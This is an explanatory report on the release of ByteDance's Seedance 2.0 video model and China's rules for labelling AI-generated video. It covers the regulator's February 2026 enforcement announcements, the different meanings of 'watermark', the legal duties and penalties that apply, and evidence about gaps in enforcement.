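# Seedance 2.0 and China's rules for labelling AI-generated video

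## The release of Seedance 2.0 and the regulator's announcements in February 2026

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that generates short videos with sound. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns the video app Douyin and created its overseas counterpart TikTok, released the model in China on 12 February 2026. AI-generated video in China falls under the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures). These took effect on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets the size, position and format of the labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, wrote the Labelling Measures with three other agencies and leads enforcement.

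On the day of the release, the CAC announced that it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 pieces of content in a campaign over unlabelled AI material. Seedance clips were spreading quickly at the time, and the model's promoters advertised downloads without a watermark. *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, called the two developments a regulatory puzzle and asked why rules written for this situation seemed not to be working. The puzzle arises partly because people use "watermark" for at least four different things, and partly because some coverage merged two separate CAC announcements.

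### The model and its release

Seedance 2.0 generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds from a written description, and users can add images, audio or other videos for reference. According to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest of AI news, ByteDance presented the model as able to work out the order of a story from the prompt and cut between several shots. The characters, lighting and style stay consistent across shots, and the soundtrack matches the picture. Particle.news' *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 Beta Shows Hyper-Real Video as China Media Stocks Climb*, a summary of the first reactions, adds claims of accurate lip movement in several languages. Early users animated manga pages, made their own scenes from *Dragon Ball* and *Pokémon*, and produced photorealistic sports footage. Labels matter most for realistic clips like the sports footage, because viewers may have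 no other way to tell that nobody filmed them.

Testing began a few days before the release. Trivium China's *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026), a briefing of 10 February, dates the first limited access to the preceding weekend, 7 and 8 February. The testers were selected users of Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese image and video generator, which is called Dreamina overseas. Jimeng is a generation service, while Douyin is a distribution platform, where people publish what they have made on Jimeng or elsewhere. ByteDance owns both, so it has duties under the Labelling Measures both when a video is generated and when it is published.

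The Seedance team imposed the first restriction while the test was still running. On 10 February it suspended the use of real people's images and videos as reference material, Dou (2026) reported for the business news service Yicai in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*. Until then, a tester could upload a photograph of somebody and receive a video of that person doing something they had never done. The team said it was responding to public feedback and making urgent changes. Clips that closely copied the looks of public figures had already started an argument about portrait rights, which allow people under Chinese law to control the use of their likeness. A label would not have settled that argument, because it identifies a video as synthetic but does not show whether the person in it agreed to appear.

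ByteDance officially released the model on 12 February and added it the same day to the phone, desktop and web versions of Doubao, its AI chatbot. The public could now use the model, which had previously been limited to selected testers. The next day Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform also known as RedNote, announced that it would restrict the distribution of AI-generated posts that their authors had not labelled. Dou links that decision directly to the Seedance clips and to users' complaints about fake videos of public figures.

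On 15 February ByteDance announced further limits, this time on realistic faces and protected characters, in a week when American film studios were accusing it of copyright infringement. The model later reached Jianying, ByteDance's video editor, and its overseas version CapCut with a similar block in place. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article on that release, describes a CapCut filter that rejects input images containing real faces or copyrighted characters. Both February restrictions governed what a user could put into the model or ask it to depict, not the marks on the finished file, which the labelling rules cover.

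### Two announcements on one day

The CAC published the first of its two 12 February announcements on its official WeChat account. It was a report on past enforcement, with a selection of typical cases. The technology news site TechNode, citing the notice, reported that the campaign had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items that broke the law or other rules. The CAC also ordered platforms to step up their own inspections.

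Merits & Tree's digest sorts the cases into five groups. In the first, accounts posted invented scenes without an AI label to attract traffic: a dog rescuing a baby at a high-speed railway station, a dog defusing a bomb, and a crocodile attacking people. In the second, accounts used face-swapping and voice-cloning to pose as athletes, actors, presenters and business figures, or sold unauthorised videos in which a celebrity appeared to send the buyer New Year greetings. The third covers fake pictures and videos of fires. In the fourth, accounts used AI to put cartoon characters that children like into violent or grotesque scenes, such as a knife cutting into the head of a My Little Pony character.

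The fifth group covers people who helped others remove labels. It includes no deceptive videos. Accounts on Xiaohongshu shared tutorials and software for doing this, and shops on the trading sites Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo sold them. One post advertised a tool for removing the watermark from Doubao images.

The CAC's digest names Weibo, Kuaishou, Bilibili, WeChat, Douyin and Baidu, as well as Xiaohongshu and the three trading sites. ByteDance is connected to the cases as the owner of Douyin, where some of the offending accounts had posted, and indirectly as the maker of Doubao, whose marks other people were removing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026), an entry in a database of regulation, describes the cases as investigations into platforms. However, all the cases in the digest are against account holders and shops, and none concerns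 a generation service that failed to label its output.

Reports disagree about what happened to the accounts. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, wrote that the regulator had ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 of them. TechNode wrote of penalties, and Dou wrote that the CAC had "investigated" the accounts. The wording in Merits & Tree's digest is closer to TechNode's. For every group of cases, the digest describes the accounts as having been "dealt with" according to law and the platforms' own agreements, which could mean a temporary ban on posting or a permanent closure. "Penalised" is therefore a safer word than "removed", and the figure of 13,421 is poor evidence of how many accounts were removed.

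Neither TechNode nor the digest says what period the totals cover. Li calls the action the first major one that the regulator had disclosed since labels became mandatory, so the figures could go back to September 2025, but they might equally cover a few weeks. Nobody can derive a monthly rate of removal from them. They also don't count only videos, since the cases include still pictures and advertisements for software. Much of the material would have been a problem even with a label, because a false report of a fire disturbs public order and an unauthorised celebrity greeting infringes somebody's rights. In the first three groups, the missing label made a deception work, and it seems to have been the deception that drew the regulator's attention. The examples don't include an AI landscape or a harmless joke posted without a label, though the Labelling Measures require the person who posts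 such content to declare it as well.

The digest's account of the notice does not mention Seedance, and the dates make it an unlikely source of the removed material. The CAC was reporting on work it had finished by 12 February, the day the public first gained access to the model. The only Seedance clips that could have been among the 543,000 items were those made by a limited group of testers in the previous five days or so, and no report identifies any. The removals therefore show how the CAC treated the output of earlier tools, but not whether it tolerated or punished unlabelled Seedance videos.

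With the second announcement, the CAC opened a month-long clean-up of the internet for the Spring Festival, the Lunar New Year holiday, which ran from 15 to 23 February in 2026. Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* (2026) translates the campaign's official name as "Clear and Bright: 2026 Creating a Joyful and Harmonious Spring Festival Online Environment". The CAC runs many of its campaigns under the series title "Clear and Bright".

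AI content was one of several targets of the monthlong campaign. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, first lists content that stirs up hostility between men and women or plays on fears of marriage and childbearing, then displays of wealth. The AI material on the list is mass-produced, repetitive posts with confused logic and little content, which the CAC called junk information. The campaign also targeted rumours about holiday travel, the supply of goods and public emergencies, as well as people who impersonate public figures. Platforms were to watch their home pages, trending lists, recommendations and comment sections with particular care. AFP's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content* (2026) reports that, at a time of year when families gather, the CAC singled out mass-produced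 AI stories about quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law or between siblings.

The two announcements are easy to confuse because both cover doctored cartoons and impersonation. Dou treats them separately, but ChinaTalk combines them, describing the 540,000 removals as the CAC's crackdown before the Lunar New Year on unlabelled or "garbage" AI content. The removals were already complete when the holiday campaign opened, and the two actions addressed different problems. The first, which is the only one directly relevant to the labelling rules, targeted AI material whose origin the account holder had concealed. In the second, as Jiang and AFP describe it, AI content was targeted for being worthless, vulgar or upsetting, even if it was correctly labelled.

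### Four things called a watermark

The remaining confusion comes from the phrase "watermark-free". A watermark ordinarily means any mark on a picture that shows where the picture came from. In the argument over Seedance, the word has referred to four things, which differ in where they are placed and whether the law requires them.

A brand watermark is the visible logo or name of a company or product, such as the app's name in a corner of the frame. It advertises the maker, and Chinese labelling law does not require it.

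An explicit label is a notice that viewers can plainly see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" on the picture, telling them that the content is synthetic. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes explicit and implicit labels as the two main types in the Chinese rules. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of GB 45438-2025, has a separate chapter for each.

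An implicit label is a record in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in its header. Viewers do not see it, but a platform's software can read it when someone uploads the file. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, lists its contents as a statement that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a number that identifies the item. According to the study, explicit labels are required only in some circumstances, but every file must carry an implicit label, even when the user has asked for a copy without a visible mark.

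A digital watermark is also invisible, but it is part of the picture or sound itself. The software makes changes to the image or audio that are too small for a person to perceive, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The Labelling Measures encourage companies to use digital watermarks but do not require them.

Writers switch between these meanings, often within a page. The OCPL study uses "watermark" for both product branding and the explicit label. The post about Doubao images in the CAC's fifth group of cases offered to remove a "watermark", and the regulator treated it as an offer to remove the AI label. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the later release of Seedance 2.0 put an invisible watermark on its output. An engineer might therefore correctly describe a clip as watermarked even though the person who downloaded it sees no watermark.

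ChinaTalk, which reports that ByteDance promoted watermark-free videos, does not specify which mark was missing. If it was only the logo, no labelling rule applied. If the explicit label was missing, whether this was allowed depends on an exception in the Labelling Measures, which lets a generation service omit that label if a user requests this and certain conditions are met. There is no such exception for the implicit label. A single download setting could also remove more than one mark if a service prints its logo and the words "AI-generated" together.

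The CAC's notice dealt with people who already had an AI-generated file and published it without a declaration, or who sold others the means to remove its label. Neither ByteDance's announcements nor the regulator's figures alone can explain how a Chinese company could offer AI video without a watermark in the same week that the regulator was removing AI content for lack of a label.

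## What the law requires of an AI-generated video

Suppose a Jimeng user types a description and receives a 15-second vertical clip, 720 by 1,280 pixels, of a woman wading through a flooded street. Both the woman and the flood are invented. The user downloads the clip and posts it on a distribution platform. Chinese law places duties on the service that generated the clip, the app store that offers the service's app, the user who posts the clip and the platform that shows it.

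Most of these duties are in the Labelling Measures. In a Q&A published with the Measures in March 2025, the CAC described them as a "normative document" that adds detail to labelling requirements in three earlier regulations. The two that matter most for video are the Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022 and the generative AI rules of 2023.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, the CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions), which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The term covers both a wholly generated video and a real recording in which software has replaced a face.

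Article 16 requires the provider to keep logs and to mark everything that users generate or edit with its service. The mark must not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label if the service could confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, the generation or manipulation of faces and poses, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. A provider whose service falls outside the list only has to offer a labelling function and remind users that they can use it. The implicit and explicit labels of 2025 developed from these two articles.

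The flood clip clearly falls under Article 17, because a viewer could take it for news footage. It is less clear whether a cartoon dragon does. An annex to GB 45438-2025 lists text-to-video and image-to-video generation among the typical uses that call for an explicit label, but the annex is not binding and it repeats the condition about confusion. A company could therefore argue that its cartoons need no label. That argument would be weak if the same service also generated photorealistic people, because the Labelling Measures apply the test to the type of service, not to each clip.

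Under Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a provider that offers a function for editing faces or voices must prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent, which means consent to this particular use. The woman in the flood is invented, so no consent is needed. If the user had uploaded a neighbour's photograph and put the neighbour in the water, Article 14 would probably apply. Some doubt remains because it mentions only "editing" a face, whereas the next article, on security assessments, covers tools that "generate or edit" one. ByteDance went further than Article 14 requires when it suspended the use of real people as reference material on 10 February, because a prompt to users would have been enough.

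The Provisions also require providers to verify users' identities, for instance through a mobile phone number or identity card, before letting them publish anything. Providers must also check users' inputs and the model's outputs, by machine or by hand. These duties make the later labels more useful, because a generation service that complies should be able to connect a clip to an account even though the clip doesn't show the account holder's name.

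The generative AI rules add little on labelling itself and matter to it mainly because of their penalties. Article 12 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI law, is a single sentence requiring providers to label images and video according to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface, so a firm that builds its own app on another company's video model is also a provider.

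### The visible label

Under Article 4 of the Labelling Measures, a generation service must put a conspicuous notice on the opening frame of a video and at a suitable place around the playback area. It may add further notices in the middle and at the end. If it lets users download, copy or export the video, it must make sure the file contains an explicit label that meets the requirements.

Jimeng must therefore show the user two notices when the flood clip plays in the app, one on the opening frame and one beside the picture. The notice beside the picture is part of the app, so the downloaded file does not include it. The file must still carry the notice on the opening frame.

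English versions differ on whether a video must carry labels in both its opening frames and the surrounding area. The newsletter article Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* prints the Chinese text, which uses 和, "and", but translates it as "initial frames or surrounding areas". The translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is garbled here and reads "starting screens of at appropriate positions". A machine translation of the regulator's own page, Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the "and". The rest of Article 4 supports reading both places as compulsory, because it lists alternative places for text and sound labels with 或者, "or", but does not use that word for video.

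The Measures and the standard both require a label on a video's opening frame. Both use "may" for labels in the middle or at the end, so these are optional, and they cannot replace the opening label. People often wrongly describe the end label as compulsory. Geopolitechs's summary incorrectly lists a label in the middle as an alternative to the one on the opening screen.

Clause 5.4 of GB 45438-2025 specifies the label's content and format. The label must be text containing "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, together with "generated" (生成), "synthesised" (合成) or both. "AI生成" is enough, but a brand watermark that includes the letters "AI" is not, because it contains neither 生成 nor 合成. The text must be in a legible typeface at an edge or corner of the picture. Its height must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, and it must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal playing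 speed.

The flood clip's shortest side is its width, 720 pixels, so the text must be at least 5% of that, or 36 pixels, high. Using 5% of the clip's height by mistake would give 64 pixels, which is legal but almost twice the minimum. A horizontal clip of 1,280 by 720 pixels has the same minimum, and a vertical clip of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels needs text at least 54 pixels high.

The standard's illustration puts the eight characters 人工智能生成合成 ("AI-generated and synthesised") in the bottom right corner. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are high, so on the flood clip this label would be roughly 288 pixels long, which is 40% of the frame's width but about 1% of its area. "AI生成" would take up less than half that space. Jimeng could remove either label after two seconds and leave the other 13 seconds without any text. On a four-second clip, the shortest that Seedance 2.0 makes, the label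 would be visible for half the running time. The label is compulsory only at the opening, so trimming the first two seconds of a video with the minimum labelling removes the explicit label entirely.

Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes an earlier draft guide, from August 2023, that called for continuously displayed text in the corners of the screen. The text was to cover at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels high. The final standard sets a larger minimum text size for the flood clip but requires the label to be shown for a much shorter time. It keeps continuous display for notices in the surrounding interface, such as the line of text beside Jimeng's player.

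Professional productions can face further requirements. The CAC's answers allow for separate labelling rules in particular fields, and the earlier generative AI rules list news, film and television among the activities that may have their own rules. The National Radio and Television Administration is one of the four agencies that issued the Labelling Measures. In September 2026 one of its officials announced that broadcast and online programmes made with AI must carry content labels, according to Yicai's *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* (2026).

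### The record inside the file

Article 5 requires the generation service to write the implicit label into the file's metadata. GB 45438-2025 fixes the form of this record, which is a string of text under a keyword containing "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. If an invented company had made the flood clip, the record could look like this:

```
{"AIGC":{
  "Label":"1",
  "ContentProducer":"001191110000MA00EXAMP110001",
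  "ProduceID":"V7K2M9Q4T1",
  "ReservedCode1":"",
  "ContentPropagator":"001191110000MA00EXAMP110001",
  "PropagateID":"V7K2M9Q4T1",
  "ReservedCode2":""
}}
```

The seven fields have the following meanings.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if somebody suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service |
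| ProduceID | The generation service's unique number for the clip |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data with which the generation service protects the content and label against tampering |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the clip |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional protective data from the platform |

When the generation service first writes the record, no platform has handled the clip, so under the standard the service repeats the producer's code and number in the platform's two fields, as in the example. A file may contain only one such record, so when the user posts the clip, the platform has to put its own details into the existing one.

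A provider may give its name or a code. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted rules for these codes on 14 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a technical guide for the company's customers, explains them digit by digit. In the example, "00" is the version of the coding rules, the first "1" means that the provider is an organisation, and the second "1" means that its registration number identifies it. That 18-character number follows. The next "1" stands for a generation service (a distribution platform would have a "2"), and "0001" is the number of the service or model.

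The record has to be stored where a platform's software will look for it. On 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, TC260 adopted a practice guide that specifies where to put it in MP4, MOV, AVI, MKV, WebM and FLV files. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025) reports that the guide also gives a general method for other formats and worked examples using the software tools ffmpeg and exiftool. TC260 had opened a consultation on the guide in June, but companies that waited for the final version had only days to adapt their systems.

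The record has no field for when the clip was made, though a company could build a date into its own item number. The standard permits digital watermarks, but an annex states that it sets no requirements for them. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on identity standards for AI agents, incorrectly lists a "generation timestamp" among the metadata fields and incorrectly says that the standard specifies watermark formats.

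The CAC said it left digital watermarks voluntary because watermarking multimedia files was still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs, and that it chose metadata as a cheaper method. A company that adds a watermark must still write the metadata record. The opening of Alibaba Cloud's guide describes the required identifiers as metadata tags or digital watermarks, which could be read to mean that a watermark is enough. A later example in the guide correctly includes visible text and a metadata record as well as an invisible watermark.

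*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, makes a similar error in describing the Measures as requiring explicit labels "and/or" implicit ones. By default, a service that produces realistic video must supply both. The only exception, in Article 9, applies to the explicit label.

A metadata record is easy to read, but anyone who can edit the header can change the provider's code or delete the entry. A generation service can use the standard's first reserved field to store a digital signature calculated from the other information. If someone later changes that information, it will no longer match the signature. Companies may leave the field empty, as in the flood example, and a platform that receives such a record cannot tell from the record alone whether someone has altered it.

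### The platform's notice to viewers

Once the user uploads the clip, Article 6 requires the distribution platform to check the metadata for an implicit label and, depending on what it finds, place one of three notices around the published video. The notices correspond to three grades, which Inside Privacy calls confirmed, possible and suspected.

| What the platform finds | What the notice must convey | Value of "Label" |
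|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the user | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither of these, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases the platform must also add its own name or code and a content number to the file's metadata. The platform's notices appear beside the video, separate from the text the generation service put in the picture. A viewer could see both during the first two seconds of the flood clip and only the platform's notice after that.

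The notice that viewers see depends heavily on which file the user uploads. If it is the original from Jimeng, the platform reads the value 1 and must tell viewers plainly that AI made the clip. If the user instead plays the clip on a phone and records the screen, the recording is a new file with no AIGC record. If the user declares it, viewers learn only that the clip "may" be AI-generated, even though the person who made it has confirmed that it is. If the user doesn't declare it but the platform notices "AI生成" in the corner, the notice is weaker still. If the platform detects nothing, Article 6 does not require a notice.

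The strongest notice therefore depends on metadata, and a user's declaration alone is not enough. This caution has a reason: a platform cannot easily verify a declaration, and some users might call a genuine video fake. However, honest users whose files have lost their metadata get a less accurate notice than they asked for. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted by Geopolitechs, recalled that the drafters gave considerable attention to what platforms should do with content that needed a label but arrived without one.

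Article 6 also does not say how hard a platform must look for traces of AI, beyond requiring it to check the metadata. The third grade applies only where the platform "detects" something, and neither the Measures nor the standard sets a minimum success rate for detection.

The platform must also provide a labelling function and remind users to declare AI content. For an unlabelled video, Article 6 prescribes a notice and does not require the platform to delete the video or close the account that posted it. The removals that the CAC announced in February 2026 must therefore have had a further basis, such as the ban on false information, another person's rights or the platform's agreement with its users.

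### App stores and users

Article 7 requires app stores reviewing an app for listing to ask whether it offers AI generation and, if so, to check the developer's material on labelling. The earlier Deep Synthesis Provisions required stores to check security assessments and registrations, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that broke the rules. Neither text requires stores to test the videos an app produces, so Jimeng's store listing shows at most that its labelling documents passed a review.

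Article 12 requires companies to give the regulator material on labelling when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Article 8 requires them to explain in the service agreement how they label content and what the labels look like, and to prompt users to read the agreement.

Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content through a distribution platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The duty begins with publication, so the user can keep the flood clip on a phone without declaring anything. It applies even if the clip is not misleading or the file already has both labels from Jimeng.

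Article 10 forbids any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so. The ban on tools and services covers the sellers of removal software in the CAC's February cases, even if they never posted an AI video themselves. The article also prohibits improper labelling that harms another person's rights. Someone who put a false AI label on a genuine recording to discredit the person who filmed it could break that rule.

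The Labelling Measures forbid removing labels "maliciously", so they may not cover an editor who cuts the first two seconds of the flood clip only to improve its pace, particularly if the clip then goes online with a declaration. Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the Labelling Measures did not repeal, forbids everyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks that Articles 16 and 17 require. It does not require malice, so the editor's cut could still be a breach.

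### The available penalties

The Labelling Measures set no fines. Article 13 leaves breaches to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which must act under other laws and regulations. The consequences for the flood clip therefore depend on who broke which duty and whether the clip did harm beyond the missing label.

The most direct penalties for a generation service that supplies unlabelled video are in Article 21 of the generative AI rules in AGORA's database. Regulators must first apply any penalty in the Cybersecurity Law or another statute. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service, which could cost a large company much more than a fine. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, regulators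 can also order services with major information security risks to stop registering new users or updating information. After a labelling case in April 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) listed inquiries, correction orders and warnings, along with penalties for individuals.

It is less clear whether the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine for a missing label alone. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026 with higher fines and a new article on AI, Article 20, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 20 supports AI research and calls for better ethical norms and risk monitoring, but does not mention labels. Article 24 is more relevant because it requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, and GB 45438-2025 is a mandatory standard. The text of Article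 24 is in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Article 62, which sets the fines, covers only three breaches of Article 24: installing malicious programs, failing to deal promptly with security defects or other risks, and ending security maintenance without permission. It does not list failure to meet a mandatory standard. A regulator could argue that a missing label is one of the "other risks" that the company failed to deal with, though the wording does not clearly support that reading. If the argument succeeded and the company refused to make corrections or caused harm, the ordinary fine would be RMB 50,000 to 500,000, with RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for the managers directly responsible.

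Distribution platforms face larger fines for a different violation, failing to act on prohibited information. Article 49 of the law requires network operators to stop the spread of information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, once they discover it. They must also delete it or take similar action, keep records and report it. Article 69, in CSET's translation, sets the fines.

| Circumstances | Fine for the company | Fine for responsible individuals |
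|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | RMB 50,000 to 500,000, at the regulator's discretion | None specified |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | RMB 500,000 to 2 million | RMB 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | RMB 2 million to 10 million | RMB 200,000 to 1 million |

The maximum fine is about 1.5 million US dollars at CSET's exchange rate. For cases in the second row, regulators may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke its licence. For those in the third, they must order a measure of this kind. Article 73 allows lighter penalties or none where the general law on administrative penalties provides for them.

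A missing label does not by itself make a clip prohibited information. The flood clip could become prohibited if the user presented it as a real disaster, because Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids fabricating or spreading false information that disrupts economic or social order. A platform that discovered this would have to stop the clip from spreading, and placing an AI notice beside it might not be enough. An unlabelled clip of an imaginary landscape would break the labelling rules but would not give the platform this reason to delete it.

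The user can also be liable for the false story itself. Under the Cybersecurity Law, people who publish prohibited information are punished under other laws, which allow the police to impose administrative penalties and prosecutors to bring charges if the conduct is criminal. In two reported cases, the offence was the false story rather than the absence of a label. Geopolitechs recounts that the police detained a man for eight days in March 2025, before the Labelling Measures took effect, over an AI-generated rumour that a celebrity had lost a fortune gambling. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reports a later case in which a woman in Sichuan received an administrative punishment for publishing fake news that she had generated with Doubao.

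## The case that the rules were not working

These duties had applied for five and a half months when ChinaTalk published its article on Seedance. China had one of the world's most ambitious systems for labelling AI content and a regulator experienced in controlling what people see online, yet unlabelled AI video was easy to find on Chinese social media. ByteDance was promoting watermark-free output. Clips from foreign models lacked the metadata that Chinese platforms check for, and no platform wanted to be stricter than its competitors. The author concludes that the state tolerated some unlabelled video because AI video served its other interests.

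### Unlabelled clips on Chinese platforms

Most of the article's examples are harmless, such as ancient towns that do not exist, real places in China with details slightly wrong, and landscapes realistic enough to fool an untrained eye. The author's mother sends such clips and asks whether the author has been to the places shown. The author also found clips on Xiaohongshu that mix filmed and generated material, such as a real hill or building under clouds whose movement is obviously artificial. It is unclear whether the rules require a label on such clips.

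These are personal impressions. The author does not say how many clips they watched or what share had no label. Platforms probably recommend more AI video to people who look for it, which makes the problem seem larger. But the author could count only the clips they recognised as AI-generated, often by their flaws, and would have missed the most convincing ones.

Irene Zhang made a similar observation in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (December 2025), calling the labelling rules a "nothingburger". Zhang wrote that companies had rushed to comply in September, but the momentum then faded and enforcement was "uneven at best". Zhang saw unlabelled AI content on Xiaohongshu and WeChat almost every day, and hardly ever saw a label on AI-generated text. In one example, the only hint that a video was synthetic was the account's name, "Mimi Loves AI".

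Zilan Qian, who wrote the OCPL study, still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat in early June 2026, after further enforcement campaigns. The study also cites ChinaTalk's February observation, but this is not separate evidence. The observations come from three people, two of whom wrote for the same newsletter, and none of them published a sample that others could check.

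The CAC itself provided better evidence, since a regulator has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own rules. In March 2026 the CAC said that platforms were labelling short videos by inconsistent standards, that some AI-generated videos had no proper label, and that this was seriously misleading the public, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China guides website platforms*.

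The month before, a senior CAC official had sounded much more satisfied. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates a 2 February article by Yu Yonghe, head of the regulator's Network Management Technology Bureau. Yu wrote that the main platforms had largely complied, and cited a survey in which 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels one month after the rules took effect. Both accounts can be true, since labels could have become much more common while a great many clips still lacked them. Neither includes the share of AI videos without a label.

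### How clips arrive without a label

The article's most striking example is ByteDance's promotion of watermark-free video. The author thought it made the CAC look less in control, even as the regulator announced more than half a million removals. But the article does not say which mark was missing or mention the Article 9 exception.

The case is weaker if every download was lawful, but viewers of a clip with no visible label still depend on its metadata and on the honesty of the person who posts it. Such clips were also a standard product rather than a rare exception for professionals. OCPL found that ByteDance offered watermark-free output to Jimeng's paying users and made it the default on its overseas service.

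The rules also have a gap for foreign models. Clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media, but only Chinese companies have to write the metadata record that GB 45438-2025 prescribes, so a platform that checks a Sora clip for that record won't find it, even if OpenAI has marked the file in some other way.

Users must still declare these clips, and a foreign mark would count as a trace of AI if the platform noticed it. But Yu's article confirms that the CAC chose not to make detection compulsory, given what platforms were technically able to do. If the user stays silent and the platform detects nothing, the clip can appear without a notice, and only the user has clearly broken a rule. OCPL points out that Chinese companies' overseas services widen this gap, because people in China can reach them through a virtual private network and post the results at home.

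The author's last explanation is that Chinese platforms compete for users, so none wants to have the strictest checks. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a platform that relaxed its checks for fear of losing users, and Xiaohongshu is a counterexample. It moved against unlabelled AI posts in February, and from January to April 2026 it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, which OCPL considers well beyond what the state required. However, more than 800,000 of these cases were accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 were AI-generated fake posts, so most were not unlabelled videos.

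OCPL's explanation is that automated accounts threaten the contact between people on which Xiaohongshu's business depends, while a platform that earns its money from traffic may prefer to tolerate synthetic content. Competition therefore pushes some platforms to be stricter and others to be more lenient. Yet Zhang, Qian and the February article all found unlabelled clips on Xiaohongshu. If a platform with a commercial reason to be strict still misses unlabelled clips, reluctance to act cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the problem must be that AI video is hard to detect.

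### Comparing the removals with the volume of video

ChinaTalk argues that the CAC's total of about 540,000 removals is small compared with the number of videos people post in a single day, which is roughly 34 million on TikTok and 100 million across Meta's services. The article puts the removals at "well under 1%" of a day's output. That is correct for Meta (0.5%) and for the two companies combined, but not for TikTok alone (1.6%).

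The TikTok figure may be far too low. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how TikTok assigns ID numbers to posts, which let them collect nearly every post from one full hour and from one minute of every hour over a day in April 2024. They estimated 269 million posts for the day, including those users later deleted or made private. The removals equal 0.2% of that total.

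The more serious problem is that both companies' figures come from outside mainland China, where TikTok is not officially available. However, a Chinese total gives much the same answer, so the author was right about the scale. OCPL puts daily video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million, and the removals equal about 0.4% of them.

Most of the videos in each of these totals need no AI label, such as those people filmed of their own dinner. In the TikTok sample, only 0.5% of posts were tagged as AI-generated. Steel and colleagues treat this as a minimum because they also found untagged AI content. The share has probably risen since 2024.

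A count of AI clips is more relevant. Xinhua's *China records over 1 billion online audiovisual users* (2026) reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were produced in 2025, over 14 times as many as the year before. It cites a report from the China Netcasting Services Association, and Guangming Daily's *《中国网络视听发展研究报告(2026)》出炉* (2026) gives the same total. That averages about 5.5 million clips a day, so the CAC's removals equal about a tenth of one day's output.

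| Source of the daily figure | What it counts | Daily volume | Removals as a share of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
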